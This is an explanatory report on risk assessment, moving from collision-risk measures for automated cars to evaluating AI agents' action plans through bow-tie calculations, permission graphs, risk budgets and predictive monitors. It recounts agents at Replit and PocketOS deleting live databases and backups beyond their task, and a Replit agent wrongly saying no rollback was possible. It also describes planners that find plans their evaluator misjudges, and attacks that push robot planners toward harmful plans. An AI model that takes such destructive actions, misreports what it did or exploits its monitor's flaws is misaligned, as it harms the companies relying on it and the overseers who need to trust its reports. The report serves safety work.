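In a test that scored trajectories after the event, FutureRisk ranked collisions clearly better than the older measures. The score uses the whole four seconds, including any collision, and Luo and colleagues state that it isn't an online predictor. It can help engineers compare two planners in the same scene, but the result doesn't show how well a car could have foreseen the collisions.

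About one trajectory in five in this dataset ends in a collision. On a real road the share would be tiny, so a monitor with the same AUC would produce mostly false alarms. The scores also aren't probabilities and can't be read as collision frequencies. In one scene, a trajectory that collided scored 0.962, while another that stayed clear for the four seconds scored 0.975. The higher score may be reasonable, because the second car was 3.4 m from another vehicle and still closing in.

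Luo and colleagues also report a circular test. Their second dataset had no collision labels, so they calculated them from overlapping vehicle outlines. A competing method then reached an AUC of 0.990 because it used the same calculation as an input. The researchers mark this result as circular and base their claims about collisions on the first dataset.

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a live prediction. Its neural network predicts the risk over the next few seconds from past movements alone. The reported AUC of 0.792 isn't comparable with the 0.793 for FutureRisk, which also uses the later movements and was tested on other data. A risk formula produced the labels used to train the network. Such training can make the formula faster to apply, but it provides no evidence that the formula predicts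 accidents.

### A sound formula with wrong inputs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last seconds. The times in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) are relative to the impact:

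- **5.6 s before:** The radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path.
- **5.2 to 2.7 s before:** The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each switch the software ignores her earlier movement. It predicts that she will stand still or travel along the next lane.
- **2.6 s before:** The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane.
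- **1.5 s before:** She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her.
- **1.2 s before:** The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency.
- **0.2 s before:** After a built-in delay of one second, it sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually.
- **Impact:** The car hits her at 39 mph.

An infinite time to collision is the correct result for a stationary object in the next lane. The mistake came before the calculation, so a better formula would not have helped. The car had detected an object when it was still more than five seconds away, and within the software's own braking limits it needed about 42 m to stop, or just over two seconds of driving at 45 mph.

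Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software suppressed braking and did not warn the operator. A rough calculation suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. This assumes the brakes reached full strength immediately, which the software's limits did not allow.

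The software was only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of watching the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators contributed. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated that braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out the kind of error that mattered most in the crash.

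Any test that gives a risk formula the true positions of everyone on the road fails to show how the formula performs when the car's software perceives them wrongly. Engineers need to run the formula on what the software perceived at the time and compare the results with an independent record of what was there. Accident-free driving is weak evidence by comparison. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. By the calculation for event-free hours, that many trips without a fatal collision would show only that the rate is below about one in 17,000 trips.

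### When conditions change

A monitor can become badly calibrated when the rate of dangerous situations changes, even if its sensors and software stay the same. In the base-rate example, about 1% of the monitor's alarms are correct when one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. If the car moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre where one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, 9% of the alarms are correct. A car that still treated each alarm as a 1% chance of danger would respond too weakly.

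The relationship between a warning sign and accidents can change between places too. Li and colleagues found that the association between hard braking and accidents was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California, after the same adjustments. They suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain this. A risk model fitted in Virginia would greatly overstate the accident risk that hard braking indicates in California.

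The choice of test data can have a similar effect. The Miami recordings come from a collection that deliberately favours busy and unusual encounters, and Anis and colleagues warn that their results don't describe average traffic. Engineers can limit such errors by checking calibration separately for each city, season and software version, but each check then has fewer accidents to compare the estimates with.

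### When the response prevents the accident

Suppose a car meets 1,000 situations and correctly estimates that each has a 10% chance of ending in a collision if it does nothing. Without braking, it would collide in about 100 of them. It brakes every time, which prevents 95 of those collisions. The records now contain 1,000 estimates of 10% and five collisions, so the estimates look 20 times too high. If engineers "corrected" them to 0.5%, the car might stop braking in these situations, and the collisions would return.

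The comparison in the FutureRisk paper shows how successful evasive action can distort a risk measure. If a vehicle swerves in time, the vehicles' actual paths never overlap. A time to collision (TTC) calculated from those paths makes the encounter look harmless, which is why its correlation with evasive action is close to zero. Predicted TTC does better because it is based on what would have happened if everyone had carried on as before.

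Engineers can compare the estimate with a simulation in which the car doesn't respond, but the result depends on the motion model, which is often one of the things they want to test. They can also count evasive manoeuvres as signs of danger, as Luo and colleagues did in training. Training without the evasive-manoeuvre labels raised the AUC for collisions slightly, to 0.821, but lowered the correlation with evasive action from 0.276 to 0.082.

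Evasive manoeuvres are poor evidence of danger if the risk estimate triggers them. When a car brakes hard after a false alarm, the record looks like a narrow escape and seems to confirm the alarm. A cleaner test is to run the monitor in a car with a human driver and record its estimates without acting on them. Collisions remain rare because the driver also prevents accidents, but the driver's braking doesn't depend on the estimate, so it can count as independent evidence.

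## Applying the method to an AI agent's action plan

Much of dynamic risk assessment works without equations of motion. A bow-tie calculation multiplies how often something goes wrong by how often each barrier fails, and the arithmetic is the same whether the barrier is an emergency brake or a data backup. Capability checks, risk budgets and staged responses don't depend on physics either. A plan evaluator could use all of these methods to judge an AI agent's proposed actions, if someone can supply the probabilities.

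### Deleting old database records

Suppose a company has an AI agent delete the records of customers who left more than seven years ago. The agent proposes to write a query that selects these records and to do a dry run, which lists the selected records without deleting anything. It will then confirm that a backup exists and delete the records. (All numbers in this example are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

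As a bow-tie diagram, the plan contains:

- a threat, which is that the query also matches live records, those of current customers, in 2% of such plans
- a barrier against the threat, the dry run, which catches 90% of these errors
- the top event, in which the agent deletes live records
- a barrier after the top event, the backup, which restores the records in 95% of the remaining cases
- the consequence, a permanent loss of live records.

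The loss rate is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 plans.

Now suppose the agent's credentials, the login details that determine what it may do, also allow it to erase the backup. If the faulty deletion reaches the backup, there is nothing left to restore, and the loss rate becomes

0.02 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. The query and the dry run are the same as before, but one extra permission has made a loss 20 times as likely. If the error reached the backup in only one case out of ten, the rate would be about 1 in 3,400. An evaluator that can't find out whether the credentials cover the backup has to assume 1 in 500, just as a car has to assume the worse of two situations that its sensors can't tell apart.

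Agents have made mistakes of this kind. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), which presents a framework for scoring the risk of agents' actions, lists the deletion of a database at the coding platform Replit among the failures that make companies hesitate to use agents.

### Rates per plan

A car is exposed to danger for as long as it drives, so it makes sense to measure its collision rate per minute. An agent's risk depends on what it does rather than on how long it runs, since it may wait for an hour and then delete a million records in a second. It therefore makes more sense to measure the agent's risk per plan. If the company runs 200 such plans a month and 1 in 10,000 causes a loss, it will lose records once every 50 months on average. At 1 in 500, the average is once every two and a half months.

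The evaluator then needs a rule for what counts as one plan. If the agent deletes the old records in 100 batches with the same faulty query, all the batches go wrong together, and rating each one as a small separate plan would hide the total damage. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this problem with refunds. The framework puts a price on each action and refuses the action if the price exceeds the remaining budget. In one test, a $500 refund had a price of 675 units, so a budget of 500 units ruled it out. Ten $50 coupons had no price, so an agent could have given away the same $500 in small portions. A revised version adds up the payments to each customer before it sets the price.

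The situation also needs a new description. For the simulated car in *ReSonAte*, it consisted of faults, weather and the outputs of monitors. For the database plan, three other things matter:

- **Permissions** determine what an error can reach. An account that can only mark records as deleted, without erasing them, can't cause the loss at all.
- **Data sensitivity** determines how bad the loss is. Losing test data may cost an hour's work, while losing billing records may cost far more.
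- **The agent's record on similar tasks** determines how often the query is wrong. Here the difficulty is to decide which tasks are similar, since a good record with single tables says little about a query that combines five of them.

The loss rate then changes with the situation:

| Situation | Query is wrong | Dry run misses it | Backup fails | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All barriers work as intended | 2% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
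| The agent is new to this database | 8% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| The dry run used month-old data | 2% | 50% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| The error also reaches the backup | 2% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 500 |

### Checking that the barriers exist

A barrier should count only if its conditions hold, as in the conditional safety certificates for the tractor and baler. The backup counts if it is newer than the last change to the data, somebody has recently restored records from it, and the agent's account can't write to it. The dry run counts if it used the same query and data that the deletion will use. A conventional program can look up most of these facts, which is easier than estimating the grip of a wet road.

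Robots that follow plans written by a language model are a useful case in between, because the plan is text but the machine that carries it out can injure people. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed RoboGuard, which checks such plans before the robot moves:

1. The designers write general rules, such as not to harm people, and describe what the robot can do.
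2. A separate language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies the rules to a map of the surroundings. It turns them into precise rules, for example that the robot must not enter a certain region.
3. A conventional program compares the planned steps with the precise rules. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies.

The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, using attacks that make the planning model produce harmful plans. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from about 92% to below 3%, without reducing performance on safe plans. As a barrier in a bow-tie diagram, it would fail in at most about one in 30 of these cases. That figure applies to deliberate attacks on this robot. The researchers didn't measure how often the planner makes dangerous mistakes in ordinary use.

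Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the precise rules. The proof doesn't cover the step in which the separate model writes those rules. For the database, that model might turn "never delete live data" into a list of tables and dates that the agent may delete. If the model put a live table on the list by mistake, a program that checked the query against the list without error would still approve the table's deletion.

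In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, reviews research on when a robot may carry out an action proposed by a learned model. The review finds that no single line of research supplies the whole check, and divides it into seven questions. Most of them also make sense for the database plan:

| Question | Warehouse robot | Database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action fit the task and the rules on misuse? | It was told to fetch this pallet | The company asked for this deletion |
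| Is the information about the present state reliable? | The map is current | The dry run used current data |
| Is the action physically feasible? | It can stop before any obstacle | No direct counterpart |
| Is the action permitted here? | The aisle is not a restricted zone | The account may delete from this table |
| Will the action stay safe while it runs? | Nobody is about to walk into the aisle | Nobody changes the records meanwhile |
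| What happens if the answer is no? | The robot stops or asks a person | The records stay, and a person decides |
| Can somebody reconstruct the decision later? | Logs of sensor data and commands | Logs of the query and the dry run |

Equations of motion are essential for judging whether a movement is feasible, and they help predict whether it stays safe. In the review's example, a robot drives at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m to stop. A stack of goods hides part of the aisle, and only 0.8 m is reliably clear. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless and the route looks sensible, so a filter for harmful instructions would let it pass. The robot's motor controller may also accept the command if the map is out of date, and the danger comes from acting on that outdated information.

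This can happen to the database plan too. A former customer might return an hour after the dry run, and the agent would then delete an active record. Chen guards against this by storing a digital fingerprint of the relevant data with the approval. If the fingerprint has changed when the agent acts, the approval is void and the framework has to assess the action again.

### Where the probabilities could come from

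The company can estimate the three probabilities separately with Laplace's rule, which *ReSonAte* uses for the barriers of its simulated car:

- Reviewers go through 98 earlier deletion plans and find one wrong query. The estimate is (1 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 2%.
- Engineers plant 18 faulty queries in a copy of the database, and the dry run misses one. The estimate is 2/20 = 10%.
- They restore records from the backup 38 times and fail once. The estimate is 2/40 = 5%.

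These 154 tests support an estimate of 1 loss in 10,000 plans, whereas a direct test would have to run more than 10,000 plans before we could expect one loss. However, the estimate is very uncertain. One error in 98 plans is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.03% to about 5.5%, and at 5.5% the loss rate would be almost three times the estimate. The test record also may no longer apply when the company switches to a new language model.

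Planted errors can be too easy to catch. A mistyped year, for example, produces a list that looks wrong at a glance. But if the model has misunderstood which customers count as former ones, it will probably find nothing wrong when it reads the list from the dry run. The 90% detection rate, though right for typing errors, would be far too high for misunderstandings. Having a person or a differently built program read the list would make the barrier more independent.

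*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether an agent's run will become unsafe from the order in which the agent usually does things. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of these features is a state. The method counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 cases, or 17%. A program then uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, such as leaving the stove unattended for too long. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or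 adds a warning to its prompt.

For the database plan, the chain might show that the agent does a dry run in 80% of cases and skips it in 20%. Without the dry run, the loss rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The expected rate at the start is therefore

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00028,

or 2.8 in 10,000. As soon as the agent moves to delete without a dry run, the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the monitor can still intervene because the agent hasn't deleted anything yet.

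Wang and colleagues haven't tested the method on agents that work purely in software. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to control a simulated household robot, and learned each chain from 30 runs:

| Response of the monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns if the probability of staying safe is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the robot below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
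| Stops the robot below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Giving the model a warning worked better on both measures than stopping the robot at the 50% threshold. Stopping the robot at the 90% threshold prevented most of the unsafe behaviour, but also more than four-fifths of the successful work.

A second test used a driving simulator with conventional driving software. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 30% it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 s and 15.84 s ahead, and 0.01 s is too short to act on. The longest warning, 38.66 s, required a threshold of 70%, at which the monitor also flagged every safe scenario.

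The paper calls its probabilities well calibrated but reports no test of this, and the false alarms give reason for doubt. If the estimates were right, at least 30% of the drives that fell below the 70% threshold would end in a violation. Every safe drive fell below it, so at least 30% of all drives would end in a violation. That rate is possible in scenes chosen to provoke violations, but not in ordinary traffic.

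Thirty runs are also far too few to estimate the probability of rare losses. Suppose an agent has been in a state 30 times, could move to any of four states, and never moved to the unsafe one. The smoothing rule used for the household robot would still give that move a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. The plain counts used for driving would give zero. Neither estimate can distinguish a plan that loses data once in 500 cases from one that loses it once in 10,000. According to the paper's analysis, guaranteeing accuracy to within ten percentage points would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks.

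### When a language model supplies the number

It would be much simpler to ask a language model how risky a plan is. AURA mostly does this. A language model scores an action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and people can correct the scores. The framework then calculates a weighted average:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × score on each dimension) / (sum of weights).

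In AURA's sample settings, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, must take precautions if it is between 30 and 60, and must leave the decision to a person if it is above 60. In the paper's one illustrative case, an agent is about to submit personal data to an unfamiliar website. The score is 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity. Satta Chiris and Mishra say this reduces unintended registrations, but they report no measurements. AURA is a proposal, and whether its scores predict harm is an open question.

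An average can also hide the feature that matters most. Suppose a deletion scores 1 for reversibility, because nobody can undo it, and 0.1 on nine other dimensions of equal weight. The total is 19, low enough for the agent to go ahead. AURA also measures how widely the scores vary and recommends a closer look at outliers, but its sample thresholds use only the average. In a bow-tie calculation, by contrast, losing the backup multiplies the loss rate by 20, no matter how harmless everything else is.

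A more basic objection is that such a score, like the FutureRisk score for trajectories, isn't a probability. Satta Chiris and Mishra accept much of this objection. They note that language models can give different answers to questions with the same meaning, and conclude that these models alone can't evaluate risk reliably in most contexts. According to Or's review, calibration research has found that neural networks can be overconfident and that their probabilities are sensitive to conditions that differ from the training data. These findings are good reason to distrust an untested score, but they don't show how inaccurate a language model's scores would be for database plans.

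The company could find that out by using the score only to sort plans into groups and then counting the errors in each group. Suppose a model has scored 1,000 earlier plans, and reviewers found 20 wrong queries among them:

| Score | Plans | Wrong queries | Estimated error rate | Loss rate with both barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or lower | 900 | 8 | 1.0% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Above 60 | 100 | 12 | 12.7% | About 1 in 1,600 |

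The probabilities now come from the counts, so they no longer depend on how a score of 60 is interpreted. Wrong queries are common enough to count, but permanent losses are too rare. The reviewers have to examine plans with low scores as thoroughly as the others, because missed errors would make low scores seem safer than they are. If the dry run misses a larger share of the errors in one group than in the other, that group also needs its own figure for the barrier.

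### Budgets and staged responses

The threshold formula for collision alarms also works for plans. Suppose it costs €20 to have a person review a plan and €100,000 to lose the records, and the reviewer would prevent the loss. A review is then worthwhile if the loss rate exceeds

20 / (100,000 + 20),

or about 1 in 5,000. The normal plan, at 1 in 10,000, can go ahead. With credentials that let the error reach the backup, the rate is 1 in 500, so a person should look at the plan. For sensitive records whose loss would cost €1 million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000, and even the normal plan needs a review.

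Changing the plan may be cheaper than a review. The company could withdraw the agent's access to the backup, which brings the rate back to 1 in 10,000. It could also have the agent move the records to an archive for 30 days before erasing them. Chen builds such alternatives into the framework by sorting actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding data and small payments can go ahead. The other four classes each have a fixed substitute in case the action is too expensive for the budget:

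- For a change to existing data, the agent only gets a list of what would change.
- For an irreversible deletion, the framework records the proposal without carrying it out.
- A large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve.
- A commitment to an outside party, such as an email to a customer, goes to a person.

A threshold for single plans doesn't limit the total risk, because an agent could carry out any number of plans that are just acceptable. A monthly risk budget does limit the total. If the company accepts 0.02 expected losses a month, the agent can carry out 200 normal plans or 10 plans in which the error would reach the backup. As with the quantitative risk norm for cars, somebody has to decide how many losses are acceptable.

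Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose separate budgets for the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model. They define risk as expected harm. Their program would predict the system's behavior, compare the prediction with what the system does, and use a probabilistic model to infer which source best explains the difference. It could then restrict the use of that source. The paper offers an illustrative example and theorems that hold under stated assumptions.

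The database plan shows two problems with this division. An agent might delete live records because it relied on outdated documentation or because the model misread correct documentation, and the deletion would look the same in either case. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each source contributed. The three sources also leave out tools and conditions of use, and the latter would have to include the agent's permissions. The paper allows for further sources, and this plan would need them, since a permission accounts for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500.

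Chen ran a small test of a budget on a real database system, Postgres. Each action draws a reserve from the budget, an amount meant to cover the loss it might cause beyond that of its substitute. Three language models each attempted two tasks five times. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. Without the framework, these tasks led to losses of $1,350 and $700. With a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, although a call to one of the models failed in one run.

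The result is less impressive than it sounds because a budget of 500 units ruled out both deleting the table, rated at about 6,400 units, and cleaning up the rows, rated at about 5,750. When the budget was 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third did so in two. The experiment confirms that the framework blocks actions that exceed the budget, but it doesn't show whether the ratings distinguish wrong deletions from correct ones, which would matter to a company that needs old records deleted.

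A larger test, with 360 recorded sequences of proposals, had a similar outcome. Budgets of up to 5,500 units allowed no priced actions, and there were no losses. At 6,500 units, agents carried out a destructive action in 53% of the sequences, and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without the framework.

The framework guarantees that if the reserve for each action is too small with a probability of at most α, the reserves for n actions together cover the total loss with a probability of at least 1 − nα. For 50 actions and an overall probability of 95%, each reserve has to be sufficient 99.9% of the time. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 actions with no loss above its reserve. Chen hasn't yet tested whether the reserves meet this condition.

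The experiment also found that, after a refusal, the models made an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that the framework had to assess. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Repeated proposals give an evaluator that makes mistakes more chances to approve a bad plan. If it wrongly approves 10% of bad plans and judges each new version independently, an agent with three attempts gets a bad plan approved 27% of the time. The evaluator should therefore treat a reworded proposal as the same plan, and it could refer the plan to a person after a second refusal.

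## What takes the place of physics when the agent works in software

A car can predict the next seconds of traffic from a few measurements because vehicles obey the laws of motion. The methods for vehicles rely on six properties of those laws:

- A small state, such as each vehicle's position, speed and heading, is enough for a short prediction.
- Speed and acceleration have limits, so there are places a vehicle can't reach in the time available.
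- Distance gives the car time to react.
- Braking or stopping usually reduces the harm.
- Mass and speed largely determine how bad a collision would be.
- The laws stay the same whatever the car's software calculates.

An evaluator of an AI agent's plans can't take any of these for granted. Engineers can build partial substitutes, and some work better than their physical counterparts under the right conditions.

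### What the evaluator has to know

A car that can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² will be within 2.5 m of its predicted position after one second, even if the observer knows nothing about the driver. A short description of a computer, by contrast, can easily omit what matters. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand changes on a desktop, divides a computer's state into five parts: the visible screen, hidden application state such as the clipboard, stored files, running programs, and the task with its safety constraints. A screenshot shows only the first, and even there a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar.

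The database plan also depends on hidden state. Deleting a customer may automatically delete that customer's invoices, and a scheduled job may copy the deletion to a second database overnight. An evaluator that reads only the query would not predict either effect.

However, a program can look up much of this state exactly, whereas a car has to estimate the grip of the road. The evaluator can also run the plan on a copy of the system. Software mostly gives the same result from the same starting state, so a trial on a complete copy can be more reliable than any motion model. But the copy has to include everything the plan touches, and a company can't copy its customers' inboxes or its bank. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer-Using World Model* that trying actions on the real system is slow, that users can undo only some actions, and that one mistake can corrupt a document.

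### Permissions as a reachable set

An agent's permissions limit what it can touch, much as speed limits and road boundaries limit a car's reachable set. An evaluator can calculate the agent's set in three steps:

1. Start with everything the agent's account can open or change.
2. Add whatever those things give access to, such as an account whose password is in a file.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

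Suppose an agent has to tidy up a test database and can read the project folder. (This example is invented, as are the numbers in the other worked examples unless a source is given.) The folder contains an access key for the company that hosts the databases, which creates this path:

project folder → access key → hosting company's control interface → live database and backups.

| Round | Added to what the agent can touch |
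|---|---|
| Start | Test database, project folder |
| 1 | Access key |
| 2 | Control interface |
| 3 | Live database, backups |

The full set has six items. If somebody removes the key from the folder, only the first two remain. The agent can still ruin the test database, but no sequence of permitted steps leads to the live records. Like a worst-case proof for a car, this conclusion needs no probabilities. It also doesn't depend on how the language model behaves.

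PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, lost its database in a similar way on 24 April 2026. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. Using an access key with broad permissions, it deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the hosting company's interface didn't require confirmation.

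TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but warns that part of the account comes from the chatbot itself. The owners apparently hadn't realised that the key gave access to the live database, so an evaluator using their list of permissions would have missed it. Permissions are whatever somebody has configured, and they can change during a task if a colleague grants a new one or the agent finds a security flaw.

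A permission graph also helps little when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. To delete old customer records, the agent needs access to the live database, so the live records are in its reachable set whether its query is right or wrong. The company may be able to limit the permission to records more than seven years old. If it can't, the evaluator needs the probabilities from the bow-tie calculation.

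### Delays in place of distance

A car travelling at 10 m/s toward an obstacle 30 m away has three seconds to react. No comparable distance separates a test database from a live one. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and no person could have intervened between the command and its effect.

Engineers can impose a speed limit instead. If an agent may delete at most 100 records a minute, and a person needs five minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, the loss is at most 500 records:

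largest loss = permitted rate × response time.

The number of records an agent can delete before a person stops it corresponds to the distance a car covers before its brakes act. A limit on the deletion rate has to count records rather than commands, because a single command can delete everything. It also has to cover all agents together. If ten agents each have their own limit of 100 records a minute and the person takes five minutes to stop them, they could delete 5,000 records.

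Another option is to delay each deletion. If the delay is 30 minutes and a reviewer checks the queue once an hour, about half of the deletions will go through before anyone sees them. The delay therefore has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews. A delay would do harm if the action were urgent, such as blocking a stolen credit card. A limit on speed is also weak protection against leaks, because the first record to leave the company may be the one that matters.

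### Transactions, backups and the Replit deletion

A car's usual fallback is to stop. The nearest equivalent in a database is a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The database can discard the changes until the agent confirms the transaction. After that, the company needs a backup to undo them. If the agent deletes the order records at 2 p.m. and the last backup was made at 2 a.m., restoring it loses 12 hours of orders. At 50 orders an hour, that is 600 orders, unless a separate log contains them.

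Neither measure can undo an email or a payment to another company. Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If an agent stops after closing a customer's old account but before opening the new one, the customer has no account. A transaction would prevent this only if both accounts were in the same database.

The evaluator therefore needs to know which steps the company can undo, and a language model's answer to that question can be wrong. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on code changes. According to his posts, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database, making a rollback to an earlier one impossible, but he later found that the rollback worked.

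Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual and says Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The correct answer was in Replit's documentation, which already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out.

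The agent was too pessimistic, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Before a deletion, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an evaluator that wrongly counts on a backup may approve the plan. PocketOS had backups, but they were lost with the data.

After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and live databases. The separation is probably the strongest of these measures because, if it works, the live database is outside the agent's reachable set during development, and being wrong about rollback matters much less.

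### How bad a loss would be

Researchers can estimate the probability that a collision will kill a person from the impact speed and the person's age, using formulas fitted to real accidents. The evaluator of a software plan can instead count the records and people affected. If 10,000 records would cost €2 each to enter again, losing them costs €20,000.

This works for replaceable data but works badly for private information. A leaked address is harmless to most people but could endanger the life of someone hiding from a violent partner, and the two people's records may look identical in the database. Damage can also affect people other than the data's owner. PocketOS's database served car rental companies, so its loss could affect customers trying to pick up a car.

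A company can still divide losses into broad classes, as the quantitative risk norm does for injuries, and set a maximum frequency for each. Someone who knows the business has to assign the data to these classes.

### When the planner adapts to the evaluator

An AI agent's plans can change in response to the evaluator, whereas ice doesn't become more slippery because a car's software assumes good grip. Developers might train the planner to get its plans approved, or have it write many plans and submit the one with the lowest estimated risk. Both methods favour safe plans, but also plans whose risk the evaluator underestimates.

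Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans for a task. For 990 of them, the probability of a loss is 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. For the other ten, the probability is 1 in 10, but a flaw in the evaluator causes it to estimate 1 in 10,000. A plan chosen at random has about a 0.2% chance of causing a loss. The plan with the lowest estimate has a 10% chance, which is 50 times as high, even though the evaluator's estimates are correct for 99% of the plans.

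A planner that searches widely enough can find plans its evaluator misjudges, even without any intention to deceive. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on plans optimised to score well on it. Developers can keep the evaluator's scores out of the planner's training and have a second, differently built evaluator check the chosen plan. Traffic poses a milder version of this problem. Other drivers react to an automated car and may cut into the gap it leaves, but they don't try thousands of manoeuvres to find one that its software misjudges.

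### Learning to predict what an action will do

If nobody can write down how a system will respond to an action, a neural network called a world model may be able to learn it from examples. *ProbGuard* learned how often a household robot moved between a few hand-picked states. A world model for a computer is meant to predict much more, such as the whole next screen.

Guan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a model on recorded use of Word, Excel and PowerPoint to predict how an action will change the screen. Given a screenshot and a proposed action, one network describes the change in words and another draws the resulting screen. The language model GPT-5 graded the descriptions against ones it had written from the real screens before and after each action. The average grade was 0.69 out of 1, up from 0.60 before this training.

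The researchers also tested whether an agent would choose the same next action from the predicted description as from the real screen. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini did so 56% of the time, and one using Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 47% of the time. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was wrong, because two different actions can both be sensible. The test covers only one step. If each step had a 56% chance of agreement, independently of the others, all three steps of a three-step sequence would agree only 18% of the time.

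Guan and colleagues report that their world model nevertheless improved agents' decisions in Office tasks. The benefit may depend on what other information the agent has. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) finds that the benefit is small for agents that work with tutorials.

### Using the predictions to prevent harm

*SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as a world model to predict the risks of an agent's next action. Its failure analysis finds that such a check is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy. Open models without additional training often misclassified reasonable exploration as high risk.

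In a broader test, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents performed without predictions, with predictions as advice, and when they had to revise any action that the check blocked. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how well each agent followed the safety rules in digital work, and the change in its task completion score when the check could block actions.

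| Model | No prediction | Advice | Blocking | Change in completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | −4.7 |

Advice made two of the four agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer in digital work, a better result than readers might expect from the paper's title. In simulated household tasks, however, blocking reduced the share of tasks that three of the four agents completed with confirmed safety. In digital work, the agents used about 850,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task with blocking, 6.3 times as many as without predictions.

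Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in digital work. Predictions that were good for the next action were often not good for later ones, and high overall accuracy hid missed dangers. For example, if 5% of actions are risky and a model detects 40% of those with no false alarms, it is right 97% of the time but misses most of the risky actions.

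In a third experiment, the researchers corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. But predictions that the researchers had verified in an isolated copy of the system didn't prevent later violations, since a correct prediction for one action doesn't determine what the agent will do next.

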